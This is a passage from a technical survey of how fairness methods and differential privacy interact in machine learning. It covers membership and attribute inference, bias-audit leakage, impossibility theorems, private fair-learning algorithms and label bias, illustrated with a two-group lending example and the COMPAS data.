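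A fairer model can also leak as much as before. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pang and Mauw, 2025) studies spurious correlations, which hold in the training data but fail later. In one data set, most waterbirds appear against water, so a network learns to rely on the background and misclassifies waterbirds on land. An attack that wrongly flagged about 3% of other images as training images correctly identified 31% of the training images in the most exposed group and 3% in a group that fitted the pattern. On celebrity photographs, with wrongly flagged images limited to 0.1%, the figures were 4.6% and 0.3%.

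Zhang and colleagues then applied two methods that improve accuracy for the worst-served group. One trains the network to minimise that group's loss, and the other retrains only the final layer. Both worked, but leakage barely changed. On the bird photographs, the attack still identified 31% and 33% of the most exposed group, and memorisation of that group did not fall either. The attack may understate the leakage because they calibrated it on ordinarily trained networks even when they attacked the fairer ones.

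The number of classes a model could predict also affected the disparity. In a data set with 62 classes, the exceptional groups were no more exposed than the rest. Merging these into 4 classes reduced leakage for most groups but not for one exceptional group. If this pattern is general, it would matter most for yes-or-no decisions such as loans.

### Averages, and attackers with two models

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, appear to contradict Chang and Shokri. They trained small networks to recognise smiles in photographs, 90% of which showed one gender, then applied a fairness method that trains on blends of examples. The success rate of standard membership inference attacks fell from 59.8% to 53.2%, and that of attacks inferring a person's gender from the networks' scores fell from 56.5% to 47.5%, no better than guessing. They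 attribute this to the method making the networks less confident about most of their training images.

These figures are averages over all the data, and an average can hide what happens to a small subgroup. In Chang and Shokri's artificial data, the increase for the smallest subgroup was 7.6 points, but weighting each subgroup by its size would give an overall increase of about 0.3 points. The two studies also used different models and fairness methods, so both results can be correct.

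Tian and colleagues found a second attack, which uses the outputs of both the original model and its fairer replacement. Membership inference succeeded 60.6% of the time, less than a percentage point more than with the original model alone. Gender inference succeeded 75.2% of the time, an increase of almost 19 points. Such an attack is realistic, because anyone who saved a company's old scores can compare them with the new ones after the company corrects its model. Training the fairer model with DP-SGD at ε = 0.85 reduced the two success rates to 53.4% and 57.3%, but also made the model less accurate.

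Averages within a group can also mislead. Yang and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with and without DP-SGD and measured the gap in privacy risk between the most and least exposed digits. With one threshold for all images, private training seemed to widen the gap from 2.5 to 2.6 points, a difference that is probably too small to mean anything. With a separate threshold for each image, based on its results across 400 experiments, private training narrowed the gap from 4.9 to 3.5 points. The second measurement is closer to the record-by-record protection that differential privacy promises.

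### Inferring a person's group from a decision

Attribute inference can succeed without any memorisation. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, consider an attacker who sees only a yes-or-no decision and wants to know the person's group. Apart from always guessing A or always guessing B, which is right half the time, the attacker can guess A for everyone approved and B for everyone refused, or do the reverse. Averaged over the two groups, guessing A for everyone approved has a success rate of

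½ × (Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A] + Pr[Ŷ = 0 | B]) = ½ × (1 + approval rate in A − approval rate in B)

Reversing the strategy swaps the two rates, so the best possible success rate is ½ × (1 + the gap in approval rates). Under demographic parity the gap is zero, so the best possible success rate is exactly 50%.

Equalised odds gives no such guarantee. Aalmoes and colleagues prove that it reduces the attack to guessing only if the groups have the same rate of positive labels or the model is useless. They add that equalised odds still lowers the risk in practice, but it raises the risk in the two-group example. The original rule approves half of each group, so a decision reveals nothing about group membership. After the equalised-odds repair, the lender approves 61.5% of A and 50% of B, and the attack succeeds 56% of the time. The 11.5-point gap in approval rates equals t − u (0.77) multiplied by the 15-point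 difference in recorded positives. The wrong labels are the only cause of that difference, and therefore of the leak.

An attacker who also saved the old decisions can be certain that anyone the lender used to refuse and now approves belongs to A. This applies to about 11 or 12 people, although the attack's average success rate stays at 56%.

In tests on census records, an attacker could infer a person's sex from an ordinary model's decisions 58% of the time. Enforcing demographic parity brought this close to 50% but reduced the model's accuracy by 15%. Parity limits only what the decision reveals, so an attacker who knows someone's first name can still guess their sex. It doesn't prevent membership inference either, since a model can approve both sexes at the same rate and still memorise every exception.

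### Bias checks that reveal group membership

A fairness check can leak group membership even if the model leaks nothing. In finance, a separate compliance team often holds the data on race and gender that a model's developers are not allowed to see. The team tells the developers the gap in approval rates for each model they submit. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022) show in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* that these reported gaps can reveal people's protected attributes.

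A developer could submit a model that approves a single person. The sign of the gap then reveals that person's group. Such a model would look suspicious, but two ordinary models that differ in one decision reveal the group equally well. In the two-group example, the developer submits the perfect rule and then the same rule with one approval changed to a refusal. The approval rate falls by one point in that person's group, and the direction of the change in the gap reveals which group that is.

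Repeating this for each person reveals everyone's group in at most as many queries as there are people. If one group is much smaller than the other, far fewer queries are enough. The developer adds small random changes to a model's scores, asks for the gap each time, and solves for the sparsest set of group memberships that fits the answers. The number of queries needed is proportional to N × log(n/N), where N is the size of the smaller group and n is the number of people.

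The compliance team can add noise to its answers. The standard Laplace mechanism must add enough noise to cover the worst possible data set, in which one group has almost no members. For a single query at ε = 1, the median error would be 35 points, however many people the real data contain. Hamman and colleagues propose noise that depends on the actual group sizes, chosen so that the amount of noise does not reveal too much. By their formula, the median error would be 12 points with 100 people in each group and 0.12 points with 10,000. The noise in each answer has to grow with the number of queries. In their experiment on census records, the noise prevented the reconstruction, but they used ε = 100, where the formal guarantee is close to meaningless.

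### Errors and correct records look the same

Limiting memorisation protects the records that don't fit the pattern by keeping them from influencing the model. Whether this helps or harms people depends on which records are wrong. The table shows decisions for B's 50 qualified people when they are in the training data, as returning customers would be.

| | 15 wrong labels | 35 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
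| Exceptions to the pattern | 15 people with wrong labels | 15 people with correct labels |
| Model that memorises exceptions | approves 35, refuses 15 | approves 15, refuses 35 |
| Model that ignores exceptions | approves 50 | refuses 50 |

In both columns, the memorising model exposes the 15 exceptions to membership inference, and ignoring them removes that risk. In the first column, ignoring them also corrects the injustice, but in the second it denies loans to the only qualified people in B whose labels are right.

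Private training has produced results like those in the second column. Suleymanov and colleagues trained private random forests on the bank marketing data, where positive labels are rare. Membership inference fell to about the level of guessing. But accuracy for customers with positive labels fell below 5%, both for those under 25, where it dropped by 55 points, and for older customers. Accuracy rose for people with negative labels. The private forests had largely stopped predicting the rarer label, which is similar to the way clipping favors the more common label. If those positive labels were correct, the privacy protection removed nearly all of the model's accuracy for these customers.

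Keeping the exceptions, by contrast, can make a model leak more. Zhao and Zhang compared two ways of selecting 20,000 of 50,000 training photographs. Random selection kept about 40% of the mislabelled photographs, while a rule favouring photographs that the network repeatedly learned and then forgot kept 74%. The network trained on the second selection was more accurate on new photographs, at 92.6% against 90.6%, but leaked considerably more. Zhao and Zhang suggest that the mislabelled photographs contributed to the accuracy. A more likely explanation is that the rule also kept difficult photographs with correct labels, since these are hard for a network to fit too. A lender that wants to keep the correct exceptions and drop the wrong ones would need evidence from outside the training records.

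## Enforcing fairness and privacy together on biased labels

A lender may have to satisfy a fairness criterion and train its model privately. Early theory suggested that no accurate method could do both. Later algorithms come close, with guarantees that improve as the data set grows. But a guarantee that relies on labels applies to the recorded labels, which may be wrong.

### A theorem that rules out every useful model

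Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) concluded in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that a method that satisfies ε-differential privacy and always satisfies equal opportunity exactly cannot be more accurate than a constant classifier, which makes the same decision about everyone.

Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning* found a gap in their proof. The proof builds a second population on which a given classifier is supposed to become unfair, but the true positive rate there is 100% in both groups. Agarwal proves the theorem differently and extends it to approximate fairness and to most common fairness criteria, including demographic parity and equalised odds.

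The new proof relies on pure differential privacy, where δ is 0 and changing one record changes the probability of any given model by a limited factor. If training on one data set can produce a model, training on a data set that differs in one record can therefore produce it too. A chain of single changes connects any two data sets, so training on any data set could produce this model.

The second step is to show that every non-constant model is unfair on some population. Such a model must refuse someone in one group and approve someone in the other. (If it treats two people in the same group differently, anyone in the other group is treated differently from one of them.) Suppose everyone in the first group has the refused person's features, everyone in the second has the approved person's, and each group includes some qualified people. The model's true positive rate is then 0% in the first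 group and 100% in the second. A method that must never produce an unfair model can't risk producing this one, so it can produce only constant models.

The word "never" matters a lot here, as the two-group example shows. Suppose a private method almost always returns the rule "approve if x = 1", and the lender tolerates a 10-point gap in recorded true positive rates. If 4 of B's 35 recorded positives had x = 0 instead, the rule would approve only 31 of them, a gap of 11 points. Changing four records means removing four and adding four, which can lower the rule's probability by a factor of at most exp(8ε), or 2.2 at ε = 0.1. The method would therefore still return this now unfair rule at least 45% of the time. With 100 times as many people, the same gap takes 400 changes, and the factor is about 5 followed by 34 zeros. The theorem still applies, but the smallest chance of an unfair result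 that privacy allows is now negligible.

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, object that practitioners rarely use pure differential privacy, and that the proof needs both δ = 0 and a method that is always fair. With a positive δ, a model that the method produces with tiny probability on one data set can have zero probability on the next, so the proof can't carry its conclusion from one data set to another. They add that the theorem doesn't show how unfairness grows as ε falls. Agarwal acknowledges that the result might change if fairness only had to hold with high probability, or if the method only had to handle realistic data.

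Fairness and accuracy can conflict even without privacy. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) and a later version, *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity*, study data where the features determine only the probability of each label. Suppose 100 people in one group each have a 60% chance of repaying, 100 in another each have a 30% chance, and nothing else distinguishes them. The most accurate rule approves the first group and refuses the second, and makes 70 expected errors. Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate in both groups, and the most accurate rule that satisfies it refuses everyone and makes 90 expected errors.

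### Subgroups with only a few records

Sanyal and colleagues also prove their own result, which allows a positive δ. They consider populations with a few common subgroups and very many rare ones, and assume that one subgroup's label gives no information about another's.

A simple case shows why private training is less accurate for rare subgroups. Suppose a subgroup appears five times in the data, always with the same label, and both labels were equally likely beforehand. Switching all five labels can change the probability of any prediction by a factor of at most exp(5ε), or 1.65 at ε = 0.1, so no private method can predict the subgroup's label correctly more than 62% of the time on average. Without privacy, one record would be enough to predict the label perfectly.

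Their general lemma covers subgroups that appear fewer than about 0.69/ε times, provided δ is small enough. With two equally likely labels, a private method misclassifies such a subgroup more than one time in six. A second theorem gives a resulting lower limit on unfairness, defined as the error rate on rare subgroups minus the overall error rate. If rare subgroups make up 20% of the population, this limit approaches 13 percentage points as their number grows and ε falls.

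Their most striking theorem describes private methods with an overall error below 2.5% and an error on rare subgroups at least 50 percentage points higher. As stated, it assumes the method never misclassifies a subgroup that appears at least twice. No method can do this at the privacy levels in the theorem (ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01). Switching the labels of two records would have to reverse the prediction with certainty, but at these levels two changes can raise a probability from 0 to at most 4%. The lemma and the second theorem don't need this assumption.

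In experiments on small photographs and law school records, very strong privacy made the models inaccurate for everyone, which kept the gap between groups small. Once overall accuracy reached about 75% to 80%, weaker privacy narrowed the gap. Subgroup size did not fully explain the disparity. When Sanyal and colleagues divided the same celebrity photographs into subgroups of similar sizes in two different ways, private training greatly increased the disparity under one division but not the other. This may be because real subgroups share features, so a model can learn about one from another, which the theory assumes cannot happen.

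### Methods with approximate guarantees

In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019) developed two private methods for equalised odds, mainly to protect group membership. They imagine a regulator that holds data on race and helps a company build a fair model without revealing anyone's race. Encrypting the training process would not be enough, because some models, such as support vector machines, store some of their training records and can reveal the race of the people in them.

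The first method repairs a finished model:

1. Train a model without using group membership.
2. Count the people in each combination of decision, group and recorded label, and add Laplace noise to the counts.
3. Use the noisy counts to choose the approval probabilities, for each group and original decision, that give the fewest errors while keeping the groups' error rates within a tolerance τ plus a small allowance for noise.

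With two groups and 95% confidence, the guarantee for the gap in either error rate is

recorded gap ≤ τ + 40.6 / (ε × n_min − 20.3)

where n_min is the number of people in the smaller of the two groups, counting only those with the relevant recorded label. The error rate rises by at most 244/(nε) compared with the same repair without privacy, where n is the total number of people. For the two-group example at ε = 1, both limits are above 100% and therefore useless. With 100 times as many people, the limit on the gap is τ plus 1.2 points for true positive rates and τ plus 0.8 points for false positive rates, and the error rate rises by at most 1.2 points.

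The second method builds fairness into training and doesn't need group membership when it makes decisions. Training works like a game between a learner, which chooses a model with few errors and low fairness penalties, and an auditor, which increases the penalty wherever the model violates the fairness criterion. Noise in both players' choices provides the privacy. The final classifier picks one of the learner's models at random for each decision.

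The guarantee depends on M, the limit on total penalties. The gap is at most τ + (1 + 2ν)/M, and the error rate exceeds that of the best fair classifier by at most 2ν. Apart from smaller factors, ν is proportional to M/√(nε), and it is larger when one combination of group and label is rare. A larger M improves the fairness guarantee but weakens the one for accuracy. With 100 times as much data, ν falls to about a tenth, whereas the loss from privacy in the first method falls to about a hundredth.

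On a data set of about 2,000 American communities, the first method worked at reasonable values of ε and the second did not. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that banning the use of group membership in decisions can make privacy harder to achieve. In their example, one person's group can change the lowest achievable error rate by about 1/(τn) under the ban, compared with 1/n without it. With a tolerance τ of 1 percentage point, the change is 100 times larger, and a private estimate of that error rate needs correspondingly more noise.

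For demographic parity, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2024), in *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications*, protect the whole record. They train a private model, estimate each group's approval rate with added noise, and move both rates to the midpoint. To do this, they randomly refuse some people whom the model approved in one group and approve some whom it refused in the other. If each rate estimate uses a privacy budget of ε₀, the expected gap is at most

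1/(n_A ε₀) + 1/(n_B ε₀) + 1/(2√n_A) + 1/(2√n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the group sizes. The first two terms come from privacy and the last two from ordinary sampling error. At ε₀ = 0.1, the limit is 30 points with 100 people in each group and 1.2 points with 10,000. In groups of more than 400 people, sampling error contributes more than privacy does.

On the Adult data at a total ε of 3, the method had a parity gap of 0.7 points and an accuracy of 77.6%. DP-FERMI, an earlier method, had a gap of 1.8 points at almost the same accuracy. But labelling everyone a low earner would be about 76% accurate with no gap, so neither model has learned much.

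*Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) extends demographic parity to decisions with more than two outcomes. Its method first trains a private model that gives a probability for each outcome. It then uses N separate unlabelled records to learn, by noisy gradient descent, how much to raise or lower each group's scores. The privacy losses of the two stages don't accumulate, because the stages use different people's records. The expected gap between groups' outcome rates is at most the chosen tolerance plus a constant times (log N)/√N. This nearly matches the rate of the best non-private methods, although the constant depends on the privacy noise.

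That guarantee assumes N² training steps, or four million for the 2,000 unlabelled records in the artificial data set, but the experiments used only 100. There was still little difference between the private and non-private versions at ε = 0.46, and on the Adult data the method was more accurate than earlier private methods at similar gaps.

| Method | Criterion | Protects | How the extra gap shrinks |
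|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, repair | Equalised odds | Group membership | 1/(nε) |
| Jagielski and colleagues, training | Equalised odds | Group membership, sometimes the whole record | 1/√(nε), plus a term 1/M |
| Ghoukasian and Asoodeh | Demographic parity | Whole record | 1/(nε₀) plus 1/√n |
| Say and colleagues | Demographic parity | Whole record | (log N)/√N |

Jagielski and colleagues limit the gap in the training data itself, so their formulas contain no sampling error.

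### Data on which noise narrows the gap

These guarantees are worst-case limits. Whether privacy noise actually widens a gap depends on the data, and Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, study this using Chernoff information. For one group, let P₀ be the distribution of features among people with negative labels and P₁ the distribution among those with positive labels. The Chernoff information is

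C = −log [minimum over u between 0 and 1 of ∫ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u dx]

A larger C means the features separate the labels better, and the best possible classifier has an error rate of at most exp(−C). The difference in C between two groups shows how unequal their best achievable error rates are.

If the features are normally distributed with the same variance for both labels, C is the squared distance between the two averages divided by eight times the variance. Adding noise to the features increases the variance. The table applies this formula to the paper's three examples, before and after adding noise with a variance of 1.

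| Example | C in first group | C in second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 → 4.9 | 4.5 → 1.0 | 1.3 → 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 11.5 → 0.7 | 11.1 → 0.3 |
| 3 | 5.2 → 2.2 | 0.3 → 0.1 | 4.9 → 2.1 |

Noise does the most damage to a group whose features vary little. In the first example, that group is already worse off, so the gap widens. In the second, it is the better-off group, and the gap almost disappears because that group loses nearly all its advantage, without either group's features becoming more informative. Nichani and colleagues call part of this effect "free fairness", because at some levels of accuracy the noisy models had smaller gaps than the noiseless ones.

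On six numerical features from the Adult data, noise had almost no effect on the difference between men and women. On handwritten digits, where a pair of digits represented each group, noise reduced the difference. The analysis assumes that each group has its own classifier and equal numbers of positive and negative labels. It also adds noise to the features, so it doesn't apply directly to DP-SGD.

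Wrong labels can distort this measure too. In the two-group example, x separates qualified from unqualified people perfectly in both groups, so C is infinite. With the recorded labels, C is still infinite in A but only 1.47 in B. B's applicants would appear harder to judge, although the only difference is in the labels.

### Fairness methods on private synthetic data

A lender can also generate artificial records with a privacy guarantee and train an ordinary model on them. The guarantee still holds after any later step that uses only those records. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested eight fairness methods in this setting on four data sets, with ε from 0.05 to 20, three types of model and 20 repetitions. Their main generator, AIM, adds noise to counts of how often values occur together and builds records that match the noisy counts.

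| Measure | Average change in gap from adding a fairness method | Share of comparisons with a smaller gap |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | −11.9 points | 72.6% |
| Positive decisions | −8.8 points | 74.4% |
| Accuracy | +2.0 points | 40.0% |

Methods that adjusted finished predictions offered the best balance between performance and the first two measures. The better of two such methods beat the best method that changed the training data in 73% of comparisons, and the best method that changed the training process in 79%. The average advantage was small, at 0.02 and 0.03 respectively on a combined scale where 0 is perfect. Adjusting predictions requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made. In the main experiments, the researchers tuned these methods on real records that the privacy guarantee did not cover, but they reached the same conclusion with privately generated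 records.

They scored every model against the labels in held-out data. One data set came from a generator that can add label bias on purpose, but they did not report results against the labels without that bias. A good private generator will also reproduce label bias, because it preserves common patterns. If it keeps the relation between group and label in the two-group example, about 35% of its artificial members of B will have positive labels, not 50%.

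### What a joint guarantee certifies

Suppose the lender in the two-group example uses Jagielski and colleagues' first method with τ = 0 and ε = 1. The initial model approves everyone with x = 1. As in the non-private case, the repair leaves B's decisions unchanged and approves some unqualified people in A, so that A's false positive rate matches B's misleading rate of 23%.

| Total number of people | Guaranteed limit on recorded false positive gap | Possible true false positive gap |
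|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8.5 points | 15 to 32 points |
| 20,000 | 0.8 points | 22.3 to 23.9 points |
| 2,000,000 | 0.01 points | 23.1 points |

The fairness guarantee gets stronger as the data set grows, but the true gap settles at 23 points because more data reduces only the recorded gap. The true gap is the recorded gap plus a term that depends on the contamination rates and on how well the rule fits the recorded labels. Increasing ε tenfold strengthens the guarantee as much as ten times more data, but it doesn't remove that term either.

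The guarantee for true positive rates is valid in this example, but it would fail if the labels overrated unqualified people in A instead.

Wrong labels don't affect a guarantee of demographic parity, but the methods still use recorded labels to decide whom to approve. Suppose 30 of B's 50 qualified people have negative labels. Without a constraint, a lender that uses a separate rule for each group approves A's 50 qualified people and nobody in B. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's method then moves both approval rates to 25% by refusing half of A's qualified people and approving a random quarter of B. Say and colleagues' method starts from probabilities, which are 40% for B's qualified people and 0 for the rest of B, so it can reach parity by lowering the cut-off for B to just under 40%.

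| Ignoring privacy noise | No constraint | Ghoukasian and Asoodeh | Say and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, A and B | 50%, 0% | 25%, 25% | 50%, 50% |
| Qualified people approved, A and B | 100%, 0% | 50%, 25% | 100%, 100% |
| Accuracy on recorded labels | 90% | 70% | 85% |
| Accuracy on true labels | 75% | 62.5% | 100% |

Both methods achieve exact demographic parity, but one makes decisions worse overall and the other makes every decision correct. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh measure a repair's usefulness by adding up the share of original decisions it changes in each group, where a smaller total is better. By that measure the two outcomes are equally good, since each changes 50 decisions and the groups are the same size. A lender that compared accuracy on the recorded labels would prefer no constraint, and would therefore refuse every qualified person in B.

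### Clipping a corrected gradient

If the lender uses known flip rates to correct the loss before imposing a constraint, clipping can cancel the correction as early as the first training step. In the original example, the flip rate among B's qualified people is 0.3, and a logistic model starts by giving everyone a 50% chance. The table shows how strongly each record pushes the model towards approval, and negative numbers are pushes towards refusal. The average gives correctly labelled records a weight of 0.7 and flipped records a weight of 0.3.

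| Loss for B's qualified people | Positive label | Negative label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Corrected | 0.93 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Corrected, clipped at 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

The correction restores the average push to 0.5, the value for accurate labels. Clipping at 0.5 then reduces it to 0.2, the same as if the lender had made no correction.

Without noise, continued training would still reach the right estimate at this flip rate, so the immediate harm is weaker protection from noise. With σ = 10 and all 200 records in the batch, the chance that noise reverses the first step is again 2.3% for B's qualified people and practically 0 for A's. Raising the clipping bound to 0.93 preserves the correction but increases the noise for everybody, and the chance of reversal becomes 0.4% in both groups. The correction can therefore protect the groups equally, but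 A's qualified people are less protected than before.

Fairness penalties have a similar problem. Jagielski and colleagues' second method uses a penalty that gives more weight to records from rare combinations of group and label. The method doesn't clip gradients, but a lender that added the same penalty to DP-SGD would clip the gradients of the records the penalty was meant to emphasise.

### The privacy cost of estimating flip rates

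The correction also requires a flip rate, and estimating one from people's records uses some of the privacy budget. Suppose an auditor has established the true labels of B's 50 qualified people, and the lender estimates their flip rate with a budget of 0.1. The Laplace noise has a scale of 0.2, so the estimate typically differs from the true value of 0.3 by about 14 percentage points.

This error can change decisions. A lender with an 80% cut-off will approve B's qualified people only if it estimates the flip rate to be at least 12.5%. Noise pushes the estimate below that level 21% of the time, and the lender then refuses all 50 people despite the correction. Using a privacy budget of 1 for the estimate reduces the chance of this to about 1 in 10,000. But if the lender's total privacy budget is also 1, and the audited people are in the training data, none is left to train the model.

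## What must be known about label accuracy

Every calculation so far on the two-group example assumes that the 15 people in group B with x = 1 and a negative label are qualified. But the lender's records would be identical if those labels were correct.

### Two truths behind one table

The table compares the two possibilities. "Before" is the rule that approves everyone with x = 1. "After" is that rule repaired to pass equalised odds on the recorded labels by approving a random 23% of A's unqualified members.

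| | The 15 labels are wrong | The 15 labels are right |
|---|---|---|
| Truly qualified, A and B | 50, 50 | 50, 35 |
| True false positive rate before, A and B | 0%, 0% | 0%, 23% |
| True false positive rate after, A and B | 23%, 0% | 23%, 23% |
| True gap, before → after | 0 → 23 points | 23 → 0 points |

The same repair creates a 23-point gap if the labels are wrong and removes one if they are right. An auditor who has only the recorded labels can't tell which happened, because they see the figures in the second column in both cases.

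*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates the qualities a decision should rest on (the "construct space") from the measurements in the data (the "observed space"). Any guarantee about the people themselves then needs an assumption about how the two spaces are linked, and the paper describes two. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements closely reflect the qualities. Under "we're all equal", the groups are alike in the qualities that matter, so differences in the data come from how those qualities were measured. The second assumption can also be a choice rather than a factual belief. For example, a college may decide not to hold unequal schooling against its applicants, and no check of the labels could refute that decision.

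Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, match fairness criteria to worldviews. They object to disparity amplification, which occurs when a decision rule's gap in approval rates is larger than the true gap in qualification. After the repair, the lender approves 61.5% of A and 50% of B. If the 15 labels are right, the true gap is 15 points, so a gap of 11.5 points is acceptable. If they are wrong, the true gap is zero, and the 11.5-point gap is disparity amplification. Demographic parity never amplifies a gap, but if the groups really differ, it limits accuracy averaged over the two groups to at most 1 minus half the true gap, or 92.5% when that gap is 15 points.

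Yeom and Tschantz consider both worldviews unrealistic and propose a compromise in which some share of the recorded gap is real. A rule passes their test if its gap in approval rates is no larger than that share of the recorded gap. The repaired rule passes only if at least 77% of the recorded gap is real, so at most 3 of the 15 labels can be wrong. The test is easy to apply if the share is known, but the lender doesn't know it. The test also ignores which people get the loans.

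### What each assumption buys

A lender may not need to know exactly how many of the 15 labels are wrong. If k are wrong, the original rule's true false positive rate in B is (15 − k)/(65 − k), and the repair raises A's rate from 0 to 15/65. The repair narrows the true gap if k is 8 or less and widens it if k is 9 or more. The change from narrowing to widening occurs at a flip rate of about 19.5% among B's qualified people.

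The next table lists assumptions about the errors, roughly from the strongest to the weakest. The second and third also require that errors don't depend on features, and all but the last two assume that labels are right more often than wrong.

| Assumption | What the lender can work out | In the two-group example |
|---|---|---|
| Labels are accurate | True error rates, directly from the records | The 15 people are unqualified |
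| Flip rates are equal across groups but unknown | Which group has more qualified people, and a minimum for the difference | The 15 people are unqualified |
| Flip rates are unequal but known | True error rates, after a correction | At a rate of 0.3 in B, all 15 are qualified |
| Errors don't depend on features, rates unknown | The order of people within a group, and a range for the share who are qualified | From 0 to 15 labels are wrong |
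| Only an upper limit on the flip rates | A range for each true error rate | With a 10% limit, at most 3 labels are wrong |
| Nothing | Approval rates | The lender can check demographic parity only |

If both groups have the same flip rates, the recorded share of positives in each is e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁) × true share, where e₁ and e₀ are the flip rates among the truly positive and the truly negative. The recorded gap between the groups is then the true gap multiplied by 1 − e₀ − e₁, so it has the right direction but understates the size. In the example, random errors in group A would have given different labels to some people with the same x. There are no such people, so A's flip rates must be zero, and if the rates are equal, B's must be zero too. Assuming equal flip rates still doesn't make equalised odds safe in general, as the earlier case with 50 and 20 qualified people showed.

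Known rates allow the corrections described earlier, such as adjusted loss functions.

An upper limit on label errors can be enough for the lender to act without knowing which people are mislabeled. Suppose the lender is sure that every recorded positive in B is right and that at most 10% of B's qualified people have negative labels. With 35 recorded positives, at most 3 qualified people are hidden among the 65 negatives, whatever the value of x. The original rule's true positive rate in B is then between 92% and 100%, and its false positive rate is between 19% and 24%. The repair narrows the gap in false positive rates anywhere in that range.

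### Errors that depend on features

Much of the table relies on the assumption that errors don't depend on features. Suppose all 15 wrong labels belong to people in a single district, where 20 of B's 50 qualified members live. The flip rate in B is still 0.3 overall, but it is 0.75 in this district and 0 elsewhere.

A lender that uses x, group and district will refuse all 20 people there. Correcting the loss with the true overall rate of 0.3 doesn't help, because the corrected loss for these 20 people is 12.9 if the lender approves them and 7.1 if it refuses them. Equal opportunity doesn't help either, although it is normally reliable when errors affect only qualified people. The constrained rule with the fewest recorded errors refuses the 20 people and 14% of A's qualified people. Its recorded true positive rate is 86% in both groups, but the real rates are 86% in A and 60% in B.

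Deleting the district from the data would solve the problem, because the lender would go back to approving everyone with x = 1. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues study when removing a feature works in general. Extra information can hurt when labels are biased, although developers usually give a model every feature they have because they assume it can't. The table shows the average squared error of the estimated chance of repayment for B's 50 qualified people.

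| Measured against | Without district | With district |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 0.21 | 0.075 |
| True labels | 0.09 | 0.225 |

Leaving out the extra feature gives better predictions of the true label if, among people who are alike in all the other features, it is correlated with the recorded label but is either uncorrelated with the true label or correlated with it in the opposite direction. This result, from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, requires a model that is linear in the feature. They prove that if the recorded label is the true label plus noise unrelated to any feature, the usual advice is right and more features do no harm.

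The paper's main example is arrests. If two people have the same number of past arrests and one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. A model that predicts arrests will still give that person the higher risk score, which is correct as a prediction of arrest.

The researchers tested this on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. One model used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knows who actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated offences under a range of assumptions. The smaller model predicted the simulated offences better if people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and record, and the larger model did better if they offended sufficiently more. A developer cannot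 tell from the arrest data which of these holds, and so cannot use the data to decide whether to include the extra feature.

The evidence from health care is stronger because it includes a second label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data to train two models to predict medical costs. The larger model had 150 inputs, and the smaller had 128 because it left out demographics and past costs. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model picked more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

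### How few errors overturn a finding

An analyst who can't observe the true labels can still estimate how wrong the recorded ones would have to be to change a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues do this for calibration, the requirement that people with the same risk score reoffend equally often whatever their race. They again treat the labels of Black defendants as correct and suppose that some white reoffenders escaped arrest. They assume these hidden reoffenders have the risk scores that would most affect the calibration test, and look for the smallest number of them that would reverse its result.

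| | COMPAS score | Score built on Pennsylvania sentencing data |
|---|---|---|
| Result on recorded rearrests | Calibrated | Overestimates risk for white offenders |
| Hidden white reoffenders needed to reverse it | 20 | 1,001 |

For COMPAS, all 20 hidden reoffenders would need a score of 8. If the hidden reoffenders at each score can number at most a tenth of the white defendants rearrested at that score, 30 are needed. A second test, based on regression, could fail if 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, and at 7% it might fail however they were distributed.

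The Pennsylvania figure requires only 6.9% of all white reoffenders to be missing from the rearrest records, because the data contain 13,552 white offenders with a recorded rearrest. A small difference between the races in the chance of arrest could therefore explain the whole result, and such a difference is plausible for some crimes. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that policing is not a major factor.

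The COMPAS result is less alarming than it looks, because twenty people in the worst possible place can make a statistical test cross its threshold without the score being badly miscalibrated. The Pennsylvania result also depends on a favourable placement, although it spreads the hidden people over eight of the ten score levels.

On recorded rearrests, COMPAS has a lower false positive rate (23%) and a higher false negative rate (48%) for white defendants than for Black defendants. Hidden white reoffenders, no matter how many there are, could shrink one of these gaps but not both, so at least one gap is really as large as it appears. This again assumes that the labels of Black defendants are correct.

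### Judging a proxy by its causes

Health systems often have several imperfect labels and want to know which to trust. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) proposes causal criteria for choosing among them.

Some proxies are effects of the true label, as spending is an effect of illness. Such a proxy is unbiased if it doesn't depend on group among people with the same true label. For yes-or-no labels, this is the assumption of equal flip rates. Other proxies are causes of the true outcome, as high blood pressure is a cause of stroke. These are unbiased if the true outcome doesn't depend on group among people with the same proxy value.

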